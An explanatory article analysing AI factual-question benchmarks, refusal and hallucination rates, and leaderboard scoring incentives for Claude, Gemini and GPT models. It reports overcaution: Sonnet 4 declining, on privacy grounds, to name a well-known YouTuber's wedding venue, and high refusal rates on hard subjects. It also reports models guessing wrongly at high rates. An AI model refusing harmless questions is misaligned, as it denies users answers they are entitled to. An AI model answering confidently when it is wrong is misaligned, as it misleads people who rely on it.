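On SimpleQA, OpenAI found that the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and both Claude models, which means that their selective accuracy was also about the same. If ρ is the number of right answers for each wrong one and c is coverage, the average score per question is

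score = c(ρ − λ) / (1 + ρ)

If two models have the same ρ, the one that answers more questions scores higher when the error penalty λ is below ρ. When λ is above ρ, the more cautious model scores higher, but both score below zero, so declining every question would score higher still. Being more cautious therefore gave the Claude models no advantage over o3 on this test at any penalty where answering scored better than declining.

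Both Claude models refused more often on harder subjects. They refused about a third of the history questions, where models generally did well. On music, the hardest subject for nearly all the models, Opus 4 refused 62% of the questions and Sonnet 4 refused 81%. Sonnet still answered many music questions it should have declined, as only 25% of its answers were right, compared with 50% for Opus. The Claude models might also have known fewer of the answers than o3, in which case selective refusals could have raised their selective accuracy to o3's level. Making every model guess would have shown whether this happened.

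Most of the examples OpenAI published look like knowledge abstention, with the model saying it lacks reliable information. At least one was a safety refusal. Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds to say where a well-known YouTuber got married, while Opus 4 correctly named the venue. OpenAI didn't report how many refusals gave each reason, so the exercise can't show how much of the 70% came from safety training.

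The Claude models were the most willing to decline factual questions, but they did less well than o3 and o4-mini against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Part of the gap came from the automatic grader, which wrongly marked some safe replies as failures, more often for Claude than for OpenAI's models. With so few models the comparison is only suggestive, but in this case caution about facts and resistance to harmful requests didn't go together.

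The factual tests are a limited guide to everyday use. The SimpleQA questions were deliberately hard for ChatGPT, and OpenAI says such questions are almost trivial for current models that can browse the web.

### Knowledge and guessing in the models of late 2026

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience to test both knowledge and abstention, with 3,000 open-ended questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm publishes each model's accuracy, its hallucination rate (here the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right) and a net score of right answers minus wrong ones, which is the score at λ = 1.

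At the start of November 2026, a different model led each measure on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Fable 5.1 at 46.

The published figures are enough to estimate the full results for two of these models. Fable must have answered 68 − 46 = 22% of all questions incorrectly. Carbon's accuracy a must satisfy a − 0.11(1 − a) = 0.54, so it is about 59%. The table counts partial answers as declined, and its figures are rounded.

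| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy | Score at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable gives more right answers, but Carbon scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point. Unlike the Claude models in the 2025 exercise, Carbon both often declines to answer and is much more accurate than its rival on the questions it does answer.

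OpenAI's latest models also combine high accuracy with frequent guessing. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but reports a hallucination rate of 59% for it at maximum effort. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55%.

The hallucination rate can be misleading when models differ in knowledge. A model that gets 50% of questions right and 25% wrong, and declines the other 25%, has a rate of 50%. If its successor gets 70% right and 18% wrong, and declines 12%, the rate rises to 60% even though the successor gives fewer wrong answers. The lowest rate on the leaderboard in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, was 1%, for the very small MiniCPM5-1B. A model can achieve that by declining almost everything it doesn't know, however little it knows.

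The firm's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination 5%. This partly follows Kalai and colleagues' proposal that major leaderboards should penalise guessing, but the ratio creates an odd incentive. If Fable 5.1 correctly answered an extra 1% of the questions that it had previously declined, it would gain 0.10 index points for accuracy. Its hallucination rate would also rise, from 69% to 71%, because the same number of wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it did not answer correctly. That would subtract 0.11 points, cancelling the gain. A direct penalty for each wrong answer would avoid the problem.

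Accuracy and restraint can improve in the same release. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol was 8 points more accurate than GPT-6 Sol and had a lower hallucination rate, 54% compared with 60%. If the older model got half the questions right, wrong answers would have fallen from 30% of all questions to about 23%.

The leading models have also improved greatly over a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first with a net score just above zero. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33, and in November 2026 Carbon scored 54. The improvement is probably larger than these scores suggest, because the October 2026 version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

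AA-Omniscience doesn't measure how models respond to harmful requests, so a high net score can't be credited to safety training. Carbon could be declining factual questions because of knowledge tuning, a reward for declining, or safety refusals that spread to those questions. Testing the same version of Carbon on harmless requests that look dangerous would help separate these explanations. If it declined over a third of hard factual questions but answered nearly all of these requests, a general habit of refusing would be an unlikely cause.
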